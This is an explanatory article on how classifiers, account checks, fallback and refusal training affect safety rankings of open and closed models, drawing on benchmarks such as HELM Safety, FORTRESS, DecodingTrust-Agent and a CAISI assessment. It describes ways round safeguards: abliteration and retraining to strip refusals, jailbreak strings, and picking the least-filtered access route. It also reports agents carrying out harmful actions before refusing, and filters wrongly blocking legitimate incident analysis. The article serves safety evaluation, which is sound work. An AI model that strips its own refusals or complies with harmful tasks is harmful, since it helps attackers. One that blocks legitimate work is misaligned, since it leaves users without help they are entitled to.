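# Model-level and system-level safeguards in safety comparisons of open and closed AI models

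## Where the safeguards of an AI model sit

A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and lets customers send the models requests over the internet, which makes Claude a closed model. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. This makes Kimi an open-weight, or open, model. Researchers and journalists regularly compare the safety of open and closed models, and by safety they mostly mean how rarely a model helps someone who asks for malware, a nerve agent or an attack plan.

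Protections against harmful requests can be in the model itself or in the system around it. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. This learned tendency to refuse is a model-level safeguard, stored in the weights and included in every copy of them. A system-level safeguard, such as a filter on incoming requests or a ban on an account, works only where someone runs it. A tester who queries Claude through Anthropic's service encounters both kinds of safeguard, while one who downloads Kimi encounters only its refusal training. The two models' scores may still appear in the same ranking, though evaluators disagree about whether they should.

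### A harmful request to a closed service

Suppose a customer with an ordinary account asks Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, for a working exploit, meaning code that breaks into a computer system through a flaw in its software. The request takes the following route, in simplified order.

A provider can apply different rules to the same prompt depending on what it knows about the user. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is working "account trust signals" into its safeguards, and people who do legitimate defensive security work can apply to a verification program for lighter restrictions. OpenAI planned a stricter limit for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reserving the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful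 cyber tools* (2026).

Next the request goes through an input classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when a user asks the main model for something on a protected topic, or when the main model produces something harmful. Anthropic's staff write rules on what to allow and block, generate training examples from them, and train the classifier on those examples. On Opus 5 these checks run on every request. They also cover everything else the model reads, including web search results, files and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document the customer uploads can trigger a block even if the typed question is harmless.

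A provider can change how much a classifier blocks without changing the model's weights. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, with almost all biology questions blocked, because it preferred to frustrate biologists for some weeks rather than delay the model. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, and in its own testing the system diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests from Fable 5.

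OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a safeguard split between two systems. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out anything that might belong to the topic. A slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges that material against a written policy. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs only after the user has received the answer, which avoids a delay, and OpenAI can still step in if the review finds a problem. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of total computing power.

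If the exploit request gets past the input classifier, it reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse such requests. The model may decline in a sentence or two. It may also comply, because refusal training only makes refusal more likely, and a cleverly worded request, called a jailbreak, can overcome it.

An output classifier checks the answer while the model writes it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, explains that a block can come before the first word or partway through an answer, and tells them to discard any partial answer already received.

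By default, Anthropic's own apps rerun a blocked exploit request on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and show a notice that the model has changed. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Requests that try to extract a model's hidden reasoning are not rerun. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API) have to turn this fallback on. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour. A customer who selected one model may therefore get an answer from another, although Anthropic labels it when that happens.

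The last layer works after the conversation. OpenAI's account of preparing Astra for release lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption" as the layers of its approach. In *Our commitment to community safety*, the company adds that automated tools scan user content and behaviour for signs of abuse, that trained staff review flagged accounts or conversations in context, and that it may withdraw the user's access. A customer could therefore lose access days after obtaining the exploit.

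### The same request on the user's own machine

When a user downloads an open model and runs it on their own hardware, there is no account to check, and the developer receives no record of use. The smallest open models run on a laptop. No classifier screens the requests or answers unless the user installs one. Of the safeguards on a hosted model, only the refusal training remains. Released weights run without system-level safeguards are called a bare checkpoint.

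Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, sort safeguards by how much control over the model's surroundings each requires. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by removing documents on biological weapons from its training data, or train it to refuse harmful requests. They can also control it from outside with filters or restrict who has access to it. Filters and access rules fail for open weights, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without these safeguards. Knowledge removal and refusal training still work after the download, but only if the user does not modify the weights.

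Safeguard removal means changing a model's open weights so that the trained refusals disappear. Users can do this with some further training on examples of compliance, or with a calculation that deletes the pattern in the weights that produces refusals, a method known as abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search word "abliterated". The same article quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who says that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". That is right about the filters and the monitoring but too strong about the refusals, which come with the download and stay until somebody removes them.

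### Open models behind a host

Many people use open models without downloading them. A host, which may be the developer or an unrelated company, runs the weights on its own servers and sells access, much as Anthropic sells access to Claude. The host can add any system-level safeguards it likes, so an open model can have them too.

The clearest cases are developers that both publish weights and run a service. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, includes the companies' own survey answers. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models, reported a safety team of more than ten technical staff whose work includes safety classifiers and an "online safety controller". According to the index, Alibaba Cloud, developer of the Qwen models, has a two-layer strategy, with one layer handled by the team that builds the model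 and the other by Alibaba's security team. Neither entry describes how strict the filters are or which products they cover. But the entries show that requests to Z.ai's first-party endpoint, the developer's own interface to its model, can be subject to protections that don't apply to requests to the downloaded GLM weights.

A host unrelated to the model's developer has to supply its own safeguards. It can add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or not. Some guard models are free to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy written by the host and a piece of content, and returns a judgement with its reasoning. The host then decides what to do with the judgement, if anything. Some hosts add no safeguards. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI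 safety company Gray Swan, says of such deployments that a third party that hosts an open model itself wants to know that reasonable alignment is built in by default.

The name of an open model is therefore not enough to identify its safeguards. The same weights may run behind the developer's classifiers, behind a guard model that a third party chose, or without any system-level safeguards.

### Three versions that an evaluator may receive

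Closed models vary too, because a developer can give evaluators something other than the product it sells. The Future of Life Institute asks companies for the highest level of technical access they gave outside testers before a release. Its survey offers five answers, and the first three matter most for safety scores.

The lowest level of access is the production service with its normal filters. At the second level, the filters are off but the model keeps its refusal training. At the third, testers get a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The survey puts base models, which have had no post-training, in the same answer option as helpful-only models. The two deepest levels let testers retrain the model without any safety checks, or directly read and change its internal activations or weights.

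| Version | Classifiers | Refusal training | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production service | On | Present | The public |
| Same model, filters off | Off | Present | Testers chosen by the developer |
| Helpful-only model | Off | Absent | Testers chosen by the developer |
| Open weights, downloaded | None unless the user adds them | Present until someone removes it | The public |

Of the three closed versions, only the production service is open to the public. Verification programs loosen particular filters for approved customers, which puts those customers between the first row and the second. With open weights, anyone can have the model without filters, because the download doesn't include them. Anyone can also retrain the model or alter its internals, which are the survey's two deepest levels of access.

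Companies give outside testers different versions of their models. In the 2026 index, OpenAI and Meta said their testers had received a helpful-only or base model. Google DeepMind said testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked with the filters relevant to their subject turned off. For 2025 models, the Future of Life Institute recorded helpful-only or base-model access to xAI's Grok 4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. OpenAI listed all three versions for GPT-5, so different testers of that model may have worked with different protections. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers encourages deeper access. Its signatories agree to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, and its examples include model versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented".

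### What the tests count

The basic measure is the violation rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A lower rate is safer. If 8 out of 100 harmful requests get answers with usable instructions, the violation rate is 8 percent. Another AI model usually decides which answers count as harmful. In Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, a classifier marks each reply safe or unsafe.

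A harmful request can be stopped in two ways. In a model refusal, the model itself declines, for example by replying to a request for an exploit that it cannot help with breaking into systems. In an API block, the provider's system stops the request or the answer. If Anthropic's API blocked the exploit request, it would typically return a response with no text, one field giving the stop reason as "refusal", and another giving the category as "cyber".

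Anthropic uses the word "refusal" for both the model's own refusals and blocks by a classifier, which can cause confusion. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes them by form. A refusal by the model comes as ordinary text, a classifier block carries a special stopping reason, and a request that fails the input checks returns an error. Classifier blocks technically count as successful responses, so a test program that looks only for errors will miss them. Testers can tell the cases apart on this service if their program records the stopping reason along with the text.

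A false refusal is a harmless request that the model refuses or the system blocks. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer because the request mentions killing. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* collects harmless prompts that sound dangerous and pairs them with similar prompts that are unsafe. System-level safeguards also produce false refusals. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attack with advanced closed models, but CBS News reports that the models' guardrails misclassified this work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The investigators then turned to open-weight models.

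Testers need to measure how often a service refuses harmless requests as well as its violation rate, because a service that blocked every request would have a violation rate of zero. For this reason, Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of just over 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, pairs each prompt with a harmless one. It publishes two scores per model, one for the risk in the model's answers to the adversarial prompts and one for how often the model refuses the harmless ones.

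## How the difference in set-up distorts a safety score

Security researchers usually call the violation rate the attack success rate when the prompts are meant to get around a model's safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because many comparisons are between unlike things. Comparing a closed service with a bare checkpoint has this problem. The next three examples use invented figures to show how large the error can be.

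### A filter can reverse a ranking

Suppose a closed model without external filters gives harmful answers to 12 percent of the harmful prompts in a test. Its provider's filters catch three quarters of those answers, so a tester who uses the provider's service measures 3 percent. The tester also downloads an open model and runs it without filters. It gives harmful answers to 8 percent of the same prompts, so the closed model ranks as much safer.

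The open model is nevertheless safer when the set-ups match. Without filters, its rate is 8 percent, compared with 12 percent for the closed model. With an equally good filter, the open model's rate would fall to 2 percent, compared with 3 percent for the closed service. The closed model leads only because it was tested with a filter and the open model wasn't.

A filter that catches three quarters of harmful answers divides the violation rate by four. With such a filter, the closed model could have had any unfiltered violation rate below 32 percent and still scored better than the open model's 8 percent. The 3 percent figure is correct for the service, but readers can infer very little from it about the underlying model.

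The reversal depends on the filter working equally well for both models. To match the service's 3 percent, a filter around the open model must catch at least 62.5 percent of its harmful answers, which a tester can't assume. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much a single guard model's performance can vary. They worked mainly with Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak refusal training. One automated attack searched for fluent sentences to put in front of each harmful request. It succeeded 74 percent of the time against the unprotected model and 3 percent once the guard model checked prompts and answers. A second attack, in which another AI model revised its prompts based on which ones had failed, got past the same guard 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

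Readers can also create this mismatch by combining figures from different studies. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), earlier evaluations of jailbreaks tested models alone, without the content filters that usually surround them. Someone who compares an open model's rate from such a study with a closed model's rate from a test of the product repeats the mismatched comparison of 8 percent with 3 percent.

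### Scoring the prompts that the provider blocks

In the second invented example, a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a closed service. The provider's system blocks 150 of them, the model itself refuses 800, and 50 get a harmful answer.

If the tester counts blocked prompts as refusals, the violation rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. This suits testers who want to test models as an attacker would encounter them, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does. If the tester leaves the blocked prompts out, as the security firm Superagent does, the rate is 50 out of 850, or 5.9 percent.

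Neither figure measures the violation rate of the bare model. That rate could be anywhere from 5 percent, if the model would have refused all 150 blocked prompts, to 20 percent, if it would have answered them all. Excluding the blocked prompts means assuming that the model would have answered them at the same rate as the others, or about 9 of the 150. There is little reason to expect that, because a filter doesn't block prompts at random.

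With 1,000 prompts, a 5 percent rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so the difference between 5 and 5.9 percent hardly matters here. It matters more when the filters block more prompts. If the provider had blocked 600 prompts and the model had refused 350 and answered 50, the two rules would give 5 percent (50 of 1,000) and 12.5 percent (50 of 400).

Knowing which classifier blocked a prompt can narrow the range. A block by an output classifier shows that the model had begun to answer, while a block by an input classifier is no evidence of what the model would have done. Suppose 60 of the 150 blocks came from an output classifier and all 60 were correct. The model then complied with at least 110 prompts, and its true rate lies between 11 and 20 percent. A block that arrives partway through an answer strongly suggests that the output classifier acted.

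Some testers may count blocks as successful attacks by mistake. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several scoring methods, including a keyword rule that counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of 37 refusal phrases. An empty reply contains none of them, so a script that applied this rule to the example would add the 150 blocks to the 50 harmful answers and report an attack success rate of 20 percent. The service would look worse the more its filters caught.

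### Layers that stop the same prompts

In the third invented example, the developer of a closed model can switch each safeguard on and off. With no safeguards, the model answers every harmful prompt.

| Violation rate (invented) | No filters | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 100% | 10% |
| Model with refusal training | 20% | 4% |

How much of this model's safety comes from post-training depends on whether post-training or the filters are counted first. Adding refusal training to the unprotected model lowers the rate from 100 to 20 percent, a drop of 80 points. Adding it when the filters are already on lowers the rate from 10 to 4 percent, a drop of 6 points. Similarly, the filters lower the rate by 90 points if counted first and 16 if counted last. Averaging over the two orders gives post-training 43 points, but that average is an accounting convention, and there is still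 no single answer.

Ratios help a little, but they also depend on the set-up. In the example, refusal training divides the rate by 5 without filters and by 2.5 with them. If the two safeguards failed on unrelated prompts, the ratio would be 5 in both cases, and "a fivefold reduction" would be a fair answer. The combined rate would be 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent. It is 4 percent because prompts that defeat one safeguard are more likely to defeat the other.

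Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation for two layers that face the same prompts. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each layer fails alone, the rate at which both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is zero if they have nothing to do with each other. In the example the first term is 2 percent and the square root is 12 percent, so a combined rate of 4 percent means a correlation of about 0.17. Even this weak correlation doubles the number of harmful answers that get through.

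Their experiments suggest that safeguards overlap in practice too. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, including the guard model, a filter for improbable text and classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and predicted the whole stack's performance from tests of each one. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to decide, the stack let through more attacks than predicted. It also refused or blocked 83 percent of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60 percent.

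Some of the overlap arose because certain harmful requests are easy to get answered whatever safeguards are in place. Adjusting for this removed 71 percent of the association among pairs that did not include the guard model. The targets were two small models from 2023, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a current commercial service. The formula does carry over, because it is arithmetic, but only when both layers receive the same prompt. The result changes if an attacker rewrites the prompt for each layer, or if the first layer alters the text before the second receives it.

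### Other differences between set-ups

A host's filters can make an open model look safer than it is. CLS Labs, a small security company that sells model assessments, attacked Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model on the host Together AI. On the shared service, none of 150 attacks succeeded. On a dedicated endpoint, where one customer has a private copy of the model, 26.6 percent of 792 attacks did. At that rate, about 40 of the 150 should have succeeded, so luck doesn't explain the zero. CLS Labs attributes it to filters that the host applies. The figures are the company's own, and the size of the gap is uncertain because the two runs used different numbers of attacks. CLS Labs lists four more open models at zero for the same reason, and a ranking based on those scores would credit the models for the host's filters.

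Default settings can matter as much as the choice of host. Anthropic's fallback to an older model is on in its apps and off by default in the API. A tester in the app may therefore score a full answer from a model other than the one under test, while a tester on the API gets an empty reply. The filters also depend on the account, so two careful testers can send the same prompts to the same closed model in the same week and publish different rates.

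A system prompt is the instructions that an operator puts ahead of the conversation. Chat apps usually include one, which may contain safety rules. A downloaded model has only the system prompt that the user supplies, if any. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a system prompt that primed Vicuna-7B to refuse and found no measurable drop in attack success. This is weak evidence about current models, which follow such instructions more reliably, but it is a reason not to assume that a system prompt can replace missing filters.

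Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies safety failures in such models, which increasingly show these steps to users. The steps may spell out a harmful method even if the final answer is a refusal. Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its reasoning, while a closed provider can hide or shorten it. If a tester scores the reasoning as well as the answer, the open model has two chances to fail, while a closed model with hidden reasoning has only one. This is fair when comparing products, because an attacker can use any text the product displays, but it is biased against the open model as a measure of what the two models have learned to refuse.

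Finally, a service can change while keeping the same name, as Claude Fable 5 did when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier. Anthropic announced that change, but providers don't have to. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for models sold as services, draws on a 2025 audit of model substitution, the practice of answering with a different model from the one the customer paid for. CLS Labs found a 7.1 percent breach rate for the original DeepSeek R1 and 16.7 percent for the May 2025 update, R1-0528. A host that switched its customers from the original to the update without notice would more than double the breach rate. A tester who downloads the weights can keep the file and repeat the test a year later.

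### How HELM Safety and FORTRESS treat the set-up

Public benchmarks vary in how they handle these differences. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, ranks 24 models from 2024 or earlier by their combined results on five existing tests. Some were open-weight and others were available only through an API. In four of the tests, two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the written answers, and the score is the mean of their grades. The fifth test uses multiple-choice questions about bias.

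Kaiyom and colleagues give the dated version of most of the closed models, and they note that their result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies to the June 2024 release, not the October one. This guards against a change of weights but not a change of filters, which a provider can make without changing the version. They also give no rule for scoring a reply that the provider has blocked. If the software passes an empty reply to the judges, they will presumably find nothing harmful, and the block will count as a refusal.

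They did examine a similar problem with the judges. When they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, it graded only 72.8 percent of the answers that the open model DBRX had given to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o graded all of them. Most of Claude's failures were refusals, and they were concentrated among the most harmful answers. Leaving out the ungraded answers would therefore have removed many of the most harmful ones from the score of DBRX, the weakest model. The choice of judge matters even when the judges do grade the answers. CLS Labs gave the same 86 suspected breaches to three judges from different companies, which confirmed between 41.9 and 67.1 percent of them.

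The ranking in *HELM Safety* also changes with the prompts. The researchers ran some models on HarmBench a second time, after an automated jailbreak method had added strings of nonsense characters to the prompts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Plain HarmBench | With jailbreak strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 0.898 | 0.602 |
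| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.829 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3 8B (open) | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3 70B (open) | 0.640 | 0.483 |

Two scores labelled "HarmBench" may come from quite different tests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the current HELM leaderboard sends each request directly and grades the replies with its own classifier, while the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. The smaller Llama model scores below both GPT-4 models on plain requests but slightly above them under attack.

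Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark uses a finer scoring method. Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains specific, usable help. Three AI judges answer each question by majority vote, and the share of "yes" verdicts is the answer's harm score. This partly meets the recommendation in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) to treat risk as severity times likelihood instead of counting every failure equally.

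Scale AI's description of the scoring has no rule for blocked replies either. Under the published method, no judge would answer "yes" for an empty reply, so its harm score would be zero, the same as for a polite refusal. It is less clear how an empty reply to a harmless prompt would be scored, because a separate model, GPT-4o mini, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and an empty reply contains no words of refusal. If GPT-4o mini did not count empty replies as refusals, a provider's filter could lower the harm score without raising the refusal score, and the benchmark would not detect the blocking of harmless prompts, which its paired prompts are meant to measure.

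The FORTRESS ranking mixes open and closed models. On the risk score, where lower is safer, the open Llama 3.1 405B scores 20.6, better than Claude Opus 4 at 27.6, GPT-4o at 47.2 and both listed versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 54.9 and 61.7. The open DeepSeek R1 is last among the models named in the ranking, at 74.4. Scale AI doesn't name the host that served Llama. CLS Labs' results for a Llama model of the same size changed with the endpoint, so the choice of host could matter a good deal.

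### The open-closed gap in DecodingTrust-Agent

Some researchers explain the gap as well as ranking the models. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, and attacked agents inside them. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or moving money. In 1,878 of the tasks, the user is the attacker and tries to get the agent to do harm. The researchers conclude that agents built on open models are more susceptible to this direct misuse and that closed models are better aligned to resist it, which attributes the gap to safety training.

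Each agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its actions.

| Harness | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 (closed) | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 (closed) | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 (closed) | 28.9% | 86.3% |
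| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 (closed) | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 47.9% | 87.0% |

The conclusion rests on the OpenClaw rows, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro does much worse than the two GPT models. In the OpenAI harness the order is reversed, and the open GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest attack success of the three. This is partly because GPT-OSS-120B is not very capable. It completes barely a third of harmless tasks, and Chen and colleagues note that it goes along with most attacks but often fails to finish them. Its low attack success is therefore not evidence that open models are safer. DeepSeek is the only capable open model in the experiment, which is a weak basis for a claim about open models in general.

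The harness alone can produce a gap about as large as the one between DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. In OpenClaw, DeepSeek trails GPT-5.2 by 21 points, but GPT-5.2 scored 20 points lower in OpenClaw (38.6 percent) than in the OpenAI harness (58.8 percent). Chen and colleagues write that for most agents "harness design plays a dominant role in determining robustness". They ran DeepSeek only in OpenClaw, so their results don't show how much of its score comes from the way it works with that harness.

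They also optimized the attacks against a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI harness, and then used the same attacks on every agent. These attacks probably work best on models closely related to GPT-5.1. That would make OpenAI's models look worse, so it can't explain DeepSeek's poor results and, if anything, makes them look better by comparison. It may explain some of the high rates in the OpenAI harness.

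The provider's own safeguards are the bigger problem. An automated check judges whether each attack succeeded by inspecting the simulated services afterwards, for instance to see whether a payment went through. A model refusal and an API block that comes before the payment both count as failed attacks. Chen and colleagues don't separate the two or discuss provider filters in their account of the experiments. The closed models are available only through a service, and OpenAI and Anthropic run classifiers on theirs, at least for some topics and models. If such a classifier stopped some of the attacks, the model's score in the table is partly due to the classifier.

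This check does have the advantage of catching harmful actions that a judge reading text could miss. Chen and colleagues often saw agents in the OpenAI and Google harnesses carry out a harmful action and then refuse. A judge reading only the final message would have recorded a refusal.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that, in OpenClaw and against these attacks, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was easier to misuse than one running on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.2. To trace this difference to safety training, the researchers would have needed to run all the models in the same harnesses and either switch off the provider's filters for the closed models or add a matching guard to DeepSeek. They could have added the guard themselves, but switching off the filters would have needed the provider's help.

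### Which comparisons outsiders can make

A complete comparison of one open and one closed model needs six violation rates, one for each cell of the grid below. The grid shows only who could measure each rate.

| | Helpful-only | Post-trained | Post-trained with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | Anyone, by removing the refusals | Anyone | Anyone, with a guard of their choice |
| Closed model | Testers the developer selects | Testers the developer selects | Anyone with an account, but only with the provider's own filters |

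Outsiders can fill the whole open row, though the first cell only approximately. Few developers publish a helpful-only version, so the tester has to make one by safeguard removal, which may leave some refusals in place or damage the model's abilities. Researchers already work with such pairs. For example, *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with abliterated versions of the same models on software vulnerability analysis. Outsiders can also add a column that the grid lacks, for a helpful-only model behind a guard. Without this column, which corresponds to the 10 percent cell in the invented example about layers, they can't tell how far the two safeguards overlap.

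An ordinary customer can fill only the last cell of the closed row. That cell measures the model combined with filters that the customer can't inspect or move to another model, so even the last column doesn't compare two models behind the same filters. The rate also leaves out safeguards that work through the account or after the conversation. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, today's evaluations do not cover access controls and monitoring.

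Outsiders who record which replies were API blocks can still calculate a range for the closed model alone (the middle cell of the closed row), like the 5 to 20 percent in the invented example. The range is narrow when the provider blocks few prompts and nearly useless when it blocks most of them, which is likely for biology and cybersecurity prompts.

Testers chosen by the developer can measure more of the table. Those who worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the filters off could measure the middle cell for the subjects they tested. GPT-5's testers had all three versions between them, so they could measure the whole closed row, provided that someone ran the same prompts on each version.

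## The view that models should be tested as an attacker meets them

A person who wants help with a nerve agent can reach a closed model only through a service that runs the provider's filters, but can download an open model and run it without any. Some evaluators test each model in the form such a person would get, and they regard the unequal set-up as a real difference between the two. In the invented example where a closed service gave harmful answers to 3 percent of prompts and a bare open model to 8 percent, they would publish those two figures and conclude that the open model is easier to misuse. The closed model would lose its lead without the filter, but the public has no access to that version.

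On this view, evaluators who want to estimate how much harm a release makes possible should test the model with the protections an attacker would face. An attacker will leave out any guard model that a tester puts around an open model, so a score that includes the guard counts a protection that nobody can enforce. Testing a closed model with its provider's filters switched off makes the opposite mistake, because ordinary customers can't avoid those filters. The view also holds an open model's developer responsible for the result, because the developer chose to publish the weights knowing that filters wouldn't come with the download.

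### Which version an attacker gets

People can reach most models by several routes, and an attacker will look for the easiest one. Many customers may use an open model through a filtered host, but anyone who wants to avoid the filter can download the weights, so the bare checkpoint is the version to test. For a closed model, the equivalent test uses the public route with the weakest filters, which may be an app or a cloud company that resells access rather than the developer's own API. A tester who tries only the developer's API could therefore make the closed model look better protected than it is.

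In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested safeguards as an attacker would meet them. It queried models from Anthropic and OpenAI through cloud services with the system-level safeguards on, as the general public gets them. It downloaded GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and ran it on its own servers. To measure what the models can do, CAISI used versions of the closed models without the system-level safeguards, because refusals would have hidden some of their abilities. It therefore tested Claude Opus 4.8 both with and without those safeguards.

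CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API, and it warns that results there could differ, especially on safeguards. It ran the model on data-centre chips that few individuals own. An organised group can rent such chips, and people without the money or skill to do so may find a host that adds no filters. Someone acting on impulse is more likely to use Z.ai's own service, where CAISI's score for the bare model may not apply. The unequal set-up is therefore most realistic for determined attackers.

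CAISI's results understate how easily people can misuse an open model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place and calls its results a lower bound, since users can also remove the refusals from the weights.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a public ranking of 56 models, tested from an attacker's position. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the evaluation simulates how "a motivated actor" could engage with each model. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers.

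The index combines five evaluations. Four are Artificial Analysis's versions of public tests: FORTRESS (which pairs adversarial prompts with harmless ones), CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The firm developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting around them. OR-Bench mainly adds a measure of false refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which a model should answer, and a set of toxic prompts, which it should refuse.

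The index covers only offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right response depends on context. The attacker's set-up suits the chosen harms because nobody has a good reason to receive the harmful answers. It would suit a test of political bias much less well, because that bias affects ordinary users.

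Each model's score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, citing the nature of the harms. The weighting can determine whether a service with strict filters ranks above an unfiltered open model. The figures below are invented, including the double weight on refusals.

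| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with equal weights | Score if refusals count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service with filters | 97% | 80% | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Open model without filters | 85% | 95% | 90.0 | 88.3 |

The filter in this example stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The open model leads by 1.5 points if refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones count equally, and the closed service leads by 3 if refusing harmful requests counts double. At double weight, refusing one more in a hundred harmful requests makes up for wrongly refusing two more in a hundred harmless ones. Many people would accept far more than two wrong refusals to block requests about weapons that could kill thousands, but a software company whose staff ask about security flaws all day may not.

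The launch article also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. The distinction makes no difference to someone seeking harm, who gets nothing either way, but readers who want to know about the model itself need it. If the API accounted for 30 of the closed service's 97 points in the table, the model's own refusal rate could be anywhere from 67 to 97 percent, which could be lower or higher than the open model's 85 percent.

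Testers have to record API blocks separately to get even the overall score right. Stanford AIMS Lab's edition of OR-Bench detects refusals by their typical phrases, so if an API blocked a harmless prompt and returned an empty reply, the benchmark would count that reply as a helpful answer instead of a false refusal.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. With that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and its answers tended to be less detailed.

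The result was different when CAISI gave the model tasks to carry out without stating a bad purpose. In each of ten tasks from ExploitBench, a model works as an agent for up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can for a known flaw in a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 never refused. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

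The safety nonprofit SaferAI reached a harsher result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in ability.

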